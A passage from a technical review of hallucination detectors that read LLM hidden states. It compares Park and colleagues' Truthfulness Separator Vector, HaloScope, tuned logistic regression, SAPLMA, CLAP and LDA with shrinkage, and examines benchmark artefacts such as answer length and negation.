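The linear probes described so far use the model's hidden states unchanged, while Liu and colleagues' most complex detector retrained the whole model. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) leaves the weights alone but adds one learned vector, the Truthfulness Separator Vector, to the hidden states so that truthful and hallucinated answers end up further apart at the last layer. Steering vectors usually change what a model writes, but this one only helps to judge an answer the model has already written.

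Trained with as few as 32 labelled answers, the vector usually beat a neural-network probe trained on the fully labelled training set. But the comparison includes no tuned linear probe, so it is better evidence about how to use scarce labels than about the limits of linear detection.

### HaloScope and unlabelled answers

The vector's training builds on an earlier method by some of the same researchers. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, started from the fact that a deployed chatbot produces huge numbers of answers that nobody has labelled. HaloScope records the last token's hidden state for each answer, subtracts the average over all answers, and finds the directions along which the results vary most. It then gives each answer the score

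$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma_j\,(f_i \cdot v_j)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the centred hidden state, $v_j$ is the $j$-th direction and $\sigma_j$ is its singular value, which is larger for directions with more variation. HaloScope provisionally labels answers that score above a threshold as hallucinated and the rest as truthful. It then trains a neural network with 1,024 hidden units on these labels.

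Because the score squares each projection, it measures an answer's distance from the centre regardless of side. This makes it sensitive to the share of false answers. If a fraction $\pi$ of the answers is false and the two class averages differ by $\delta$, the true average is $\pi\lVert\delta\rVert$ from the centre and the false average is $(1-\pi)\lVert\delta\rVert$ from it. The false average is four times as far out as the true one when 20% of answers are false, but equally far out at 50%, where the difference in means no longer helps. Du and colleagues' argument for the score therefore assumes that most answers are truthful.

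HaloScope also needs some labels. Du and colleagues used 100 labelled validation questions to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. On answers by LLaMA-2-7b-chat to TruthfulQA, HaloScope's AUROC was 78.6, compared with 81.0 for a classifier trained on the true labels. Both papers give AUROC as a percentage, so guessing scores 50. Differences of two or three points on TruthfulQA mean little, because increasing the unlabelled answers from 500 to 512 raised the score from 75.5 to 78.6, and a different random split of the questions lowered it to 76.4.

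### How the vector works

Detection begins once the model has finished its answer. The question and answer pass through the model again, and at one chosen layer every token's hidden state changes from $h$ to

$$h + \lambda v$$

where $v$ is the learned vector and $\lambda$, its strength, is 5. The remaining layers process the altered states as usual. The detector takes the last token's state at the final layer and scales it to length 1, which gives a vector $r$. It compares $r$ with two prototypes of length 1, $\mu_T$ for truthful answers and $\mu_H$ for hallucinated ones:

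$$p(\text{truthful}) = \frac{e^{\kappa\,\mu_T \cdot r}}{e^{\kappa\,\mu_T \cdot r} + e^{\kappa\,\mu_H \cdot r}}, \qquad \kappa = 10$$

Training starts with a random vector $v$ and random prototypes. It adjusts $v$ so that each labelled answer moves towards the prototype of its own class, which requires tracing the effect of $v$ through all the later layers. Each update sets a prototype to 99% of its old value plus 1% of the current average of its class, then rescales it to length 1.

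Park and colleagues used 100 labelled validation questions to choose the layer for each model and dataset, with choices ranging from layer 4 to layer 11. Performance fell when they placed the vector in later layers. It also fell when they made $\lambda$ much larger than 5, because the vector then overwhelmed the original hidden states.

### Why this is not a linear probe

In Llama-3.1-8B the vector has 4,096 entries, almost exactly as many numbers as a logistic regression on one hidden state. The last step is even a linear probe, since the formula above simplifies to

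$$p(\text{truthful}) = \sigma\bigl(\kappa\,(\mu_T - \mu_H)\cdot r\bigr)$$

The non-linearity lies between $h$ and $r$. Suppose a linear probe with weights $w$ and constant $b$ read the hidden states at the layer where the vector enters. Its score would be

$$w \cdot (h + \lambda v) + b = w \cdot h + (\lambda\, w \cdot v + b)$$

Every answer's score would move by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same. The same would happen if the later layers and the final rescaling were linear. Any improvement from the vector therefore comes from non-linear processing that affects some answers differently from others.

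For example, a later unit might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(h - 1)$, where $h$ is one entry of the hidden state. If $h$ is 0.2 for a truthful answer and 0.8 for a false one, the unit outputs 0 for both and the distinction is lost. Adding 1 to $h$ changes the outputs to 0.2 and 0.8, and the distinction is preserved through to the last layer.

A linear probe on the earlier layer, however, could have distinguished 0.2 from 0.8 without any steering. So the vector may create a distinction that no linear probe could read, or it may only carry an existing one to the last layer. To find out which, we would need a good linear probe at the layer where the vector is added, and Park and colleagues didn't test one.

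### Labelling more answers by optimal transport

After 20 passes over the labelled answers, the method labels the unlabelled ones itself. Park and colleagues fix how many answers each class receives, because a detector trained on 32 examples might label nearly all of them truthful if it gave each answer its more probable class.

They use optimal transport, a method for moving material from sources to destinations at the lowest total cost. The sources are $M$ unlabelled answers, each with a weight of $1/M$, and the destinations are the two classes. The total weight each class receives must match its share of the labelled examples. Within those limits, the assignment $Q$ minimises

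$$-\sum_{m,c} Q_{m,c}\log P_{m,c} - \varepsilon H(Q), \qquad \varepsilon = 0.05$$

where $P_{m,c}$ is the detector's current probability that answer $m$ belongs to class $c$, divided by $M$. The first term makes it expensive to put an answer in an improbable class. The second rewards assignments that split an answer between the classes, but only slightly because $\varepsilon$ is small.

The solution raises each answer's original odds of being truthful to the power $1/\varepsilon = 20$, then multiplies the result by a constant shared by all answers. A probability of 60% means odds of 1.5, and the 20th power turns these into about 3,300. Most answers therefore get a nearly definite label, and the constant sets the cut-off. In effect, the method ranks the answers by their original odds and, if 20 of the 32 labelled examples are truthful, labels roughly the top 62.5% of the unlabelled answers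 as truthful.

The method then keeps the 128 answers for which the new label and the detector's probability agree best, adds them to the labelled set and trains for another 20 passes. About 95% of the added labels were correct on TruthfulQA and 89% on TriviaQA. When Park and colleagues raised the share of wrong labels on TruthfulQA from 5% to 25%, AUROC fell only from 84.2 to 81.3. The class shares mattered less, since assuming equal classes lowered AUROC by only one point on that dataset.

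### Published results

Park and colleagues tested the method on answers that the models had written to four question-answering datasets. They counted an answer as truthful if BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity in meaning, rated it close enough to a reference answer. They trained the vector with 32 labelled answers on TruthfulQA and 64 on each of the other datasets. They trained SAPLMA, here an MLP as in Azaria and Mitchell's original, with labels for the whole training set.

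| Model | Detector | Training labels | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | HaloScope | None | 70.6 | 76.2 | 76.1 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SAPLMA | All | 78.2 | 83.7 | 77.3 | 62.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Vector | 32 or 64 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Vector | All | 85.5 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 78.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | HaloScope | None | 81.3 | 73.4 | 76.6 | 65.7 |
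| Qwen-2.5-7B | SAPLMA | All | 81.7 | 82.0 | 81.5 | 67.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Vector | 32 or 64 | 87.3 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 73.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Vector | All | 88.7 | 84.2 | 84.8 | 76.2 |

On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the vector trained with 32 labels scores six points higher than SAPLMA and about one point lower than the vector trained on every label. The TruthfulQA test set has only about 204 questions, which gives each score a standard error of roughly three points, so the six-point lead alone isn't decisive. The 13-point lead on NQ Open, with about 900 test questions, is far too large to be chance.

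With few labels, the vector scored below SAPLMA only on TriviaQA with Qwen-2.5-7B (79.8 against 82.0). With Llama-3.1-8B, its lead on TriviaQA was only 0.3 points. TriviaQA is by far the largest of the datasets, with about 7,400 training answers compared with about 510 for TruthfulQA. SAPLMA's MLP has over a million parameters and can easily overfit 510 examples, so it may have done badly on TruthfulQA because it had too little data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap is widest on NQ Open, which has about 2,600 training answers.

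The vector kept its lead when Park and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, its score fell from 84.2 to 75.1, and SAPLMA's fell from 78.2 to 70.7. Among larger models, the vector's lead on TruthfulQA was 6.4 points in Llama-3.1-70B but only 0.5 in Qwen-2.5-14B.

The vector also kept most of its accuracy on a new dataset. After training on TruthfulQA, it scored 79.8 on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, about four points less than after training on TriviaQA itself. Park and colleagues give no such score for SAPLMA, so it is unclear whether steering transfers better than an ordinary probe. Du and colleagues report a smaller loss for HaloScope, but their test was easier because they took only the directions from TriviaQA and still trained the final classifier on answers from TruthfulQA.

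### What produces the gain

The extra labels from optimal transport account for a substantial part of the vector's lead over SAPLMA. With Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, the vector scored 80.9 without them and 84.2 with them, so they added 3.3 points of its six-point lead. On NQ Open they added 4.9 points of a 13.3-point lead. On TriviaQA the vector scored 80.8 without them, below SAPLMA's 83.7.

Using a single vector seems to matter less. Park and colleagues applied the same training procedure to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding small trainable matrices to its weights.

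| Model | Method | Trainable numbers | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 3.4 million | 83.6 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Vector | About 4,000 | 84.2 | 84.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | LoRA | 2.5 million | 85.9 | 76.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Vector | About 3,600 | 87.3 | 79.8 |

LoRA came within 1.5 points of the vector on TruthfulQA and, like the vector, beat fully labelled SAPLMA there. Both methods change the model's later computation and use the same prototypes and extra labels, so their gain over SAPLMA probably comes from something they share. The vector never did worse than LoRA and has several hundred times fewer trainable parameters, which is a good practical reason to prefer it.

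A third ablation is weak evidence for Park and colleagues' conclusion that reshaping the hidden states is critical. They removed the vector but kept the prototypes, and AUROC on TruthfulQA fell to about 52. However, nothing in this version learns to separate the classes. The prototypes start out random, and since $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$, the random start still makes up more than four fifths of each prototype after the 20 updates of the first stage. This classifier would score near 50 even if the hidden states separated true and false answers perfectly. In the full method, the slowly updated prototypes do little harm because the vector can move the answers towards them. SAPLMA's AUROC of 78.2 shows that the unsteered hidden states did contain a usable signal. A more informative ablation would have trained a logistic regression on the same 32 answers.

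### Was SAPLMA a strong enough opponent?

Park and colleagues compared the vector with 11 earlier methods. Only one of these, SAPLMA, was a probe trained on truth labels, and none was logistic regression. They ran SAPLMA at its default settings and describe no search for its best layer. For the vector, they chose the layer separately for each dataset and tried seven learning rates and five steering strengths.

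Replacing SAPLMA's neural network with a linear probe would probably have changed little by itself. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares linear and MLP probes, each at its best layer, on 12 combinations of model and dataset. The two never differ by more than one point of AUROC. Tuning can matter more than that. On supplied answers, Lee and colleagues raised the AUROC of logistic regression from 93.5 to 95.7 by lowering $C$ from 1.0 to 0.001. (The vector scored 71.0 in their main comparison, but they note that it was designed for answers a model generates itself.)

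A better-tuned SAPLMA did much better on generated answers to NQ Open. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (Mi, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) used the same MLP design on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but chose the probe's layer from eight candidates and its learning rate from four. The probe classified 75% of the answers correctly. Together with the paper's other figures, this implies that it detected about 71% of the hallucinations and accepted about 77% of the correct answers, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 74 or more. Park and colleagues reported an AUROC of 62.8 for SAPLMA on this dataset and 76.1 for the vector. The two teams used different versions of the model and different labelling methods, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, 62.8 looks low for a probe on NQ Open, the dataset where the vector's lead was widest.

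In the HaloScope experiments, Du and colleagues' classifier with true labels scored 81.0 on TruthfulQA, using ordinary hidden states from LLaMA-2-7b-chat. Park and colleagues later tested the vector on the same model and dataset, following the same set-up, and it scored 80.9. In this closer comparison, the vector needed far fewer labels but did not show its earlier six-point lead over a fully labelled classifier.

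### Scarce and plentiful labels

The case for the vector is strongest when labels are scarce. Trained on 32 or 64 labelled answers, it came within 1.3 to 4.4 points of its score with full labels. The 100 validation questions also need labels, so the TruthfulQA result used 132 labels in total, about a quarter as many as the training set contains.

No ordinary probe in the comparison had as few as 132 labels, so it is unknown whether a simple probe could do as well with that many. Some results suggest that one might come close. With 200 labels or fewer, Lee and colleagues got better results by first compressing the hidden state to three weighted sums related to the labels than by fitting logistic regression to all its entries. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) reports an AUROC of 93.6 for a linear probe with 50 labelled tokens per class, within 3.3 points of its score with full training.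 That probe reads attention heads in a model that describes images, so the result is only indirect evidence about written answers.

With all the labels, the vector beat SAPLMA in all eight combinations of model and dataset. On TriviaQA, which had the most labels, it won by only 3.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Lee and colleagues gained 2.2 points just by changing $C$, although they used supplied answers. A well-tuned linear probe could therefore plausibly close much of the gap. Testing this would require choosing a logistic regression's layer and penalty on the same 100 validation questions that Park and colleagues used for the vector, then training both detectors on the same labels.

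## A regularised linear probe against twelve alternatives on the same hidden states

Park and colleagues compared their steering vector with 11 methods, none of them a tuned linear probe. Lee and colleagues carefully tuned logistic regression and ran earlier detectors, including the steering vector, on the same answers. Logistic regression beat every published detector they tested, and they concluded that simple probes suffice. Their best evidence for this is that a neural network given the same hidden states did no better, which supports the conclusion for answers written in advance. The wide margins over some published detectors are less informative, because those detectors were designed for answers a model generates itself. A small pilot also suggests that a direction learned from answers written in advance doesn't work on generated ones.

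### The main comparison

Lee and colleagues used the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The true and false answers came from TruthfulQA (4,135 items) and two sets of conversational replies, HaluEval-Dialogue (20,000) and FaithDial (5,848). For each item, they stored the last token's hidden state at every layer. They trained each detector on four fifths of the items and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until every item had been tested. The scores below are averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

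| Detector | Layers used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five logistic regressions | Five, chosen on training data | 0.954 |
| Logistic regression | Best in hindsight | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression | Middle | 0.941 |
| CLAP, a small attention network | All | 0.928 |
| SAPLMA, here an MLP | Best in hindsight | 0.919 |
| Logistic regression | Last | 0.918 |
| Truthfulness Separator Vector | One steered, last one read | 0.710 |
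| HaloScope | One | 0.606 |
| ICR Probe, which tracks changes between layers | All | 0.578 |

The bottom three scores are weak evidence of how good those methods are. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they ran HaloScope, ICR Probe, the vector and CLAP outside the setting each was designed for, and they don't dispute the published results. HaloScope also relies on most answers being truthful, but about half the answers in a paired dataset are false.

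The vector works by changing what the later layers compute, which stored hidden states can't reproduce. Lee and colleagues used the official code but also describe running all the methods on identical stored states, so it's unclear how much the vector could steer the model. ICR Probe scores 0.578 in the paper's main comparison, while a simplified version built from the same idea scores 0.798.

The comparison with SAPLMA looks fairer, because both probes used labels and the best layer. Lee and colleagues attribute SAPLMA's lower score to the signal being linear, which leaves nothing extra for a neural network to learn. A linear signal would explain equal scores, but not why SAPLMA scored 0.033 lower. In a separate experiment, another MLP trained on the same hidden states averaged 0.952, the same as logistic regression. SAPLMA's deficit therefore probably comes from how its network was built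 or trained.

### How much the penalty matters

Logistic regression depends on its training settings too. Lee and colleagues measured the effect of their strong L2 penalty ($C$ = 0.001 instead of the default 1.0) using instruction-tuned versions of the three models, with each probe on its best layer.

| Probe | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, $C$ = 1.0 | 0.932 | 0.935 | 0.937 | 0.935 |
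| MLP | 0.949 | 0.956 | 0.947 | 0.950 |
| Logistic regression, $C$ = 0.001 | 0.951 | 0.965 | 0.954 | 0.957 |

With the default penalty, the MLP outperforms logistic regression by 0.015, which a researcher could easily take as evidence of non-linear structure. With the stronger penalty, logistic regression outperforms the MLP by 0.007 on the same hidden states.

The default is weak because there are few examples relative to the number of weights. Each TruthfulQA training set has about 3,300 items, while a hidden state in Llama or Mistral has 4,096 entries, so a weakly penalised probe can easily fit accidental patterns. But scarce data can't be the whole explanation, because the gain was largest on HaluEval, which has the most items.

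*EnsemHalDet* (2026), a detector for models that handle images as well as text, still uses the default $C$ of 1.0 for all its logistic regressions. Hussain and Kantarcioglu instead use cross-validation to choose among four values from 0.001 to 1. Training accuracy is a poor guide to choosing $C$. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), a truth probe's training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00 whether $C$ was 0.01 or infinite, but the features with the largest weights changed considerably.

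### Covariance shrinkage and the 73% figure

Even a well-regularised probe could owe its success to a single direction, the difference in means. Lee and colleagues tested this by scoring each answer along that direction alone. The difference-in-means score reached 0.834, compared with 0.952 for logistic regression. LDA, which starts from the same direction and corrects for correlated variation, reached 0.920 with shrinkage. It therefore closed 73% of the gap:

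$$\frac{0.920 - 0.834}{0.952 - 0.834} = \frac{0.086}{0.118} \approx 0.73$$

LDA needs shrinkage because it divides by estimated variances, and some of the estimates are far too small. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, explain the problem with a standard result about random matrices. Suppose hidden states with $d$ entries truly have a variance of 1 in every direction. When $n$ and $d$ are both large, the variances estimated from $n$ examples along the sample's main directions spread over the range

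$$\left[\left(1-\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2,\ \left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2\right]$$

In Lee and colleagues' FaithDial experiments, $n$ is about 4,680 and $d$ is 4,096 for two of the models, so the range would be 0.004 to 3.7. LDA would then give some directions about 240 times too much weight because the training examples varied little along them by chance. With HaluEval's 16,000 training items, the range is 0.24 to 2.3. TruthfulQA has fewer training items than a Llama or Mistral hidden state has entries, so some estimated variances are exactly zero and the matrix has no inverse.

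Shrinkage pulls the estimated matrix $\hat\Sigma$ towards one with the same variance in every direction:

$$\hat\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma + \alpha\,\tau I$$

Here $\tau$ is the average variance, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no shrinkage) to 1 (complete shrinkage). In the FaithDial example, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 raises the smallest variance from 0.004 to 0.10 and lowers the largest from 3.7 to 3.5, so the largest is about 33 times the smallest instead of about 900 times. The Ledoit–Wolf method, which Lee and colleagues cite for their LDA, chooses $\alpha$ automatically, shrinking more when the sampling noise in the matrix is large relative to the matrix's distance from the equal-variance target. Bhandari and colleagues found that it chose an $\alpha$ below 0.0001 when there were 280 or more training examples per entry.

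A side experiment by Lee and colleagues gives a rough idea of what LDA would score without shrinkage. They whitened the hidden states, rescaling them so that every direction had equal variance, and then fitted the penalised logistic regression. AUROC fell to 0.790. After whitening, the difference-in-means direction is the same as the unshrunk LDA direction, because $\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Logistic regression should also stay close to it, since no direction varies more than any other. Unshrunk LDA would therefore probably do worse than the plain difference in means, in which case shrinkage would account for all of LDA's advantage over it.

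The L2 penalty has a similar effect in logistic regression. A direction with little variance can affect the score only through a large weight, which the penalty discourages. Whitening removes this protection by scaling up the noisy directions.

The 73% figure measures how much a linear probe gains from correcting for correlated variation. Lee and colleagues take it as evidence that apparent complexity comes mostly from the difficulty of estimating covariance, not from non-linear structure. But difference-in-means, LDA and logistic regression are all linear methods, so the figure would be the same however much a non-linear probe could add.

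They also suggest that the last 0.032 of the gap may come from hidden states that aren't normally distributed. A simpler possibility is that Ledoit–Wolf sets $\alpha$ to estimate the matrix accurately, whereas they picked $C$ for its detection score.

Results from larger datasets confirm that estimation error can limit LDA's performance. When Bhandari and colleagues increased LDA's training set from 20,000 to 1.22 million examples, its AUROC for Llama-3.2-3B rose from 0.557 to 0.610, although an MLP still did better on their task.

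### One direction or many?

The paper's title calls the hallucination signal a mean shift. The most striking support for this is an experiment that removes the difference-in-means direction from the hidden states, after which logistic regression without a penalty falls from 0.928 to 0.499. However, this result was guaranteed, because *LEACE* proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess when true and false answers have the same average hidden state. The same drop would occur if the signal were spread over many directions, or if false answers just used different words from true ones. Lee and colleagues also cite the drop as evidence that the signal is genuine, but it can't support that either.

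Their other measurements suggest the difference-in-means direction is important but far from sufficient. Its AUROC of 0.834 means it ranks about one true-false pair in six the wrong way round, while logistic regression gets about one in 21 wrong. They also tried partial least squares, which compresses the hidden state into a few weighted sums that vary with the label. The first of these sums is the difference in means. A classifier using two of the sums scored 0.910, and one using five scored 0.941. A logistic regression on 100 randomly chosen entries of the hidden state scored 0.840, slightly better than the difference in means on all the entries.

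The two-sum version is meant to test the claim by Bürger and colleagues that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. The test is loose because their second direction separates true from false with opposite signs in affirmative and negated statements, and these datasets have no labels showing which statements are negated.

The best evidence that the signal is linear is that the MLP tied with logistic regression. The MLP had 256 hidden units and used the layer where logistic regression worked best. Across the nine conditions, its AUROC ranged from 0.002 below that of logistic regression to 0.001 above. If the boundary between true and false answers were strongly curved, a network of this size should have scored higher than logistic regression, at least on HaluEval with its 16,000 training items.

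Theory predicts a tie if the two classes differ only in their averages. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that when both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no score has a higher AUROC than LDA's. Lee and colleagues check whether the covariances match by comparing the 20 largest variances in each class, which correlate at 0.96 or more. This correlation is weaker evidence than the tie, because two classes can have variances of the same sizes along different directions.

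### Twelve more comparisons between linear and MLP probes

Aiersilan independently reached the same conclusion in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*. The study used instruction-tuned versions of the same three model families, compressed to four bits per weight to fit on an inexpensive graphics card. Aiersilan chose the best layer for each probe separately, which removes the possible bias against the MLP in Lee and colleagues' test.

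The datasets were TruthfulQA, HaluEval-QA, FEVER (a set of Wikipedia claims), and a synthetic set of simple facts. The linear and MLP probes' scores differed by 0.005 or less in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gap was on TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B, where the MLP scored 0.925 and the linear probe 0.915.

These 12 results are weaker evidence than their number suggests. On HaluEval-QA and the synthetic set, every probe scored at least 0.997, so a better method could hardly have scored higher. The synthetic set's 400 items also come from only 78 facts, so many of the facts in the test set must have appeared in training. In the other six combinations, each test set has about 80 items, so an AUROC near 0.91 has a standard error of roughly 0.03, though the difference between two probes on the same items can usually be estimated more precisely.

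The MLP and the linear probe also differed in accuracy despite their equal AUROCs. On the synthetic set, at the standard cut-off of 0.5, the MLP classified 97.5% to 99.2% of items correctly and the linear probe 91.3% to 96.3%. Both ranked the items almost perfectly, so the linear probe's lower accuracy was mainly due to the cut-off.

Aiersilan's study shares the main limitation of Lee and colleagues' work, because it too tests only answers supplied by the benchmarks. This setting can greatly disadvantage some methods. Detectors that sample several answers and measure the disagreement among them scored between 0.425 and 0.541, close to guessing, because they drew new answers from the question alone and did not use the answer they were supposed to judge.

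### Using several layers

Both studies found the clearest signal near the middle of the network or somewhat later, but the best layer varied with the model. Using every layer removes the need to choose one. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) present a detector that does this, called CLAP, in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*.

CLAP treats the hidden states from successive layers as a sequence, like words in a sentence. It compresses each one to 128 numbers and places an extra learned vector at the start of the sequence. One or two attention layers then combine information from the whole sequence into this vector, with weights that depend on the answer. A linear classifier takes the result as input.

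Suresh and colleagues tested CLAP on answers the models had generated themselves and found that it beat a linear probe on the last layer by 0.001 to 0.025, depending on the model. Lee and colleagues' results on supplied answers are surprisingly consistent with this, since CLAP beat last-layer logistic regression by 0.010. But they also tried logistic regression on other layers, and the middle layer alone gave a score of 0.941, compared with CLAP's 0.928. They trained CLAP on two thirds of the data and the other probes on four fifths, which may have lowered CLAP's score slightly.

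Suresh and colleagues' own ablation also suggests that CLAP's gain comes from using more layers, not from attention. They compressed each layer to 128 numbers, joined the results and fitted a linear classifier. This classifier had about half of CLAP's parameters and scored 0.827 on TriviaQA and 0.870 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.820 and 0.866 for CLAP.

The paper reports a stronger advantage for CLAP on new datasets. But compared with logistic regression on the layer that did best in validation, CLAP's average on those datasets ranged from 3.6% better to 1.6% worse across the five models.

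Lee and colleagues' LayerMix combines layers more simply. It ranks the layers by cross-validation within the training data, fits a separate logistic regression to each of the top five, and averages their probabilities. Its score of 0.954 is only 0.002 above the best single layer's, so averaging adds little accuracy. Its main benefit is that it reaches this score without using test results to choose a layer. Averaging all the layers gave 0.944, so some selection helps, but using three, seven or ten layers instead of five changed the score by at most 0.002.

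They also ran LayerMix on models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Scores generally rose with model size, and on TruthfulQA they went from 0.867 for Qwen2-0.5B to 0.979 for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. This run compared LayerMix only with single-layer logistic regression, so we can't tell from it whether an MLP would have scored any higher at 70 billion parameters.

### The twelve controlled alternatives

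Lee and colleagues built the twelve alternatives in the paper's abstract to test particular ideas about where the signal might be. They are separate from the published detectors in the main comparison, and only one, ICR-Offline, adapts a published method. Eleven of the twelve have a score on the dataset they were trained on.

| Alternative | What its classifier receives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NODE-Probe | Layers treated as steps in time, read by an MLP | 0.890 |
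| VocabBridge | Hidden state converted to 256 vocabulary dimensions | 0.885 |
| Multi-layer concat | Three whole hidden states joined together | 0.870 |
| CLDP | One LDA-type score from each of 15 layers | 0.862 |
| MSTP | Lengths and angles compared across gaps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 layers | 0.840 |
| CovFisher | 20 directions along which the two classes vary differently | 0.834 |
| RESIDE | Differences between neighbouring layers | 0.810 |
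| ICR-Offline | Length ratios and angles between neighbouring layers | 0.798 |
| DAFT | Features trained to look alike across datasets | 0.795 |
| Trajectory shape | 12 numbers describing how length changes with depth | 0.773 |
| LogitFlow | 256 vocabulary scores | 0.680 |
| Procrustes | One dataset's hidden states rotated to match another's | None |

Logistic regression scores 0.952, well above all of these, but it uses every entry of a hidden state with about 4,000 entries. Most of the alternatives reduce that hidden state to a few dozen or a few hundred derived numbers. Their low scores show that this reduction loses information, not that a complex method would fail if it kept the whole hidden state.

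Multi-layer concat joins the full hidden states from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model. Its score of 0.870 is hard to explain, because each of these layers scores higher on its own (0.910, 0.941 and 0.934). A linear probe on all three could match the middle layer by giving the other two zero weight, so the lower score probably reflects poor fitting.

Nine of the twelve alternatives, including this one, use logistic regression at $C$ = 0.001. This value worked well for a single full hidden state in an earlier sweep on Qwen2.5-7B, but the best value could be quite different for inputs of 12 or 12,000 numbers.

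CovFisher is a poor test of the idea behind it, because it finds directions along which true and false answers vary by different amounts, then applies logistic regression, which can't use a difference in spread. The paper also describes LogitFlow and VocabBridge in almost the same terms, yet their scores differ by 0.205, which raises another doubt about the comparison.

Lee and colleagues say the ranking follows how well each method preserves the mean difference. CLDP doesn't fit this account, because it targets that difference at 15 layers and still scores below NODE-Probe and VocabBridge. The twelve alternatives add much less to the case for simple probes than the single MLP trained on the full hidden state.

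### New datasets and generated answers

Every score so far comes from training and testing on the same dataset. Difference-in-means directions from different datasets are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12 (0 is perpendicular and 1 is the same direction). *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports a similar lack of overlap between linear probes trained on different tasks. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with Mistral-7B, probes trained on one dataset and adapted to another with 500 labelled examples averaged 0.703 on the second dataset, compared with 0.931 for probes trained fully on it.

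Lee and colleagues think that each dataset contains a different type of hallucination with its own direction. As evidence, they split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories and found that the halves' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.85. But the halves also share a format and a way of writing false answers, so directions that picked up traces of the writing would be similar too. Answer length isn't the explanation, since it scores between 0.511 and 0.610 on its own. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested for other traces in the wording of supplied answers.

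The problem is even clearer for answers the model writes itself. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 817 TruthfulQA examples, Lee and colleagues took the difference-in-means direction from supplied answers and used it to score generated ones. A probe on the supplied answers had scored 0.943, but the transferred direction scored 0.477, about chance. Its cosine similarity with the corresponding direction for generated answers was −0.095.

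Lee and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to supplied answers. The pilot reports no score for any probe trained on generated answers. A linear probe might still detect errors in generated answers if it were trained on labelled examples of them, and a more complex probe might do better.

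## Twenty-two detectors tested for benchmark artefacts

False answers written in advance may differ from true ones in length or phrasing, and a probe could learn that difference instead of truth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu designed *PARALLAX* to test how far such artefacts explain published scores. They ran 22 detectors on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, then four of the detectors on two of the datasets with eleven other models. The twelve models ranged from 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Logistic regression on a single layer did as well as their own multi-layer detector, and most of the other methods did much worse. Their warning about artefacts is well founded, but some of their numbers contradict one another, and the two datasets they treat as free of artefacts contain answers that other models or people wrote.

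### A control that sees only text

Their control, TXTEMB, ignores the model's activations. It turns the hallucinated answer and the reference answer into lists of word counts in which rarer words count for more (a scheme called TF-IDF), and measures how similar the two lists are:

$$s = \cos\bigl(\mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\ \mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\bigr)$$

This control has an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a set of questions with correct and hallucinated answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that if a probe does no better than the control, differences in wording are enough to explain its score. They flag any result that isn't at least 0.05 above the control.

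The formula is a questionable control because it needs the reference answer, which a real detector doesn't have. It also gives one number per pair, while AUROC requires a score for each answer. Scoring each true answer against the reference would compare it with itself, so the control should be nearly perfect on every dataset. It scores only 0.69 on TruthfulQA, so the scores must have been computed some other way, which the paper doesn't explain.

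In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test by fitting logistic regression to six features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average token length and how varied its vocabulary is. They gave the classifier neither the question nor a reference answer.

| Dataset | Text similarity | Six features |
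|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (questions) | 0.98 | 0.973 |
| MedHallu (medical questions) | 0.71 | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.715 |

The main artefact in HaluEval is answer length. The hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) told ChatGPT to write hallucinated answers only about five words longer than the correct ones, but its answers were about nine words longer on average.

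On TruthfulQA, negation is the main giveaway, because the true answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial. According to the project's web page, *judging by the cover*, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. Without the negation features, the classifier's AUROC falls from 0.715 to 0.592.

### What a near-perfect score means

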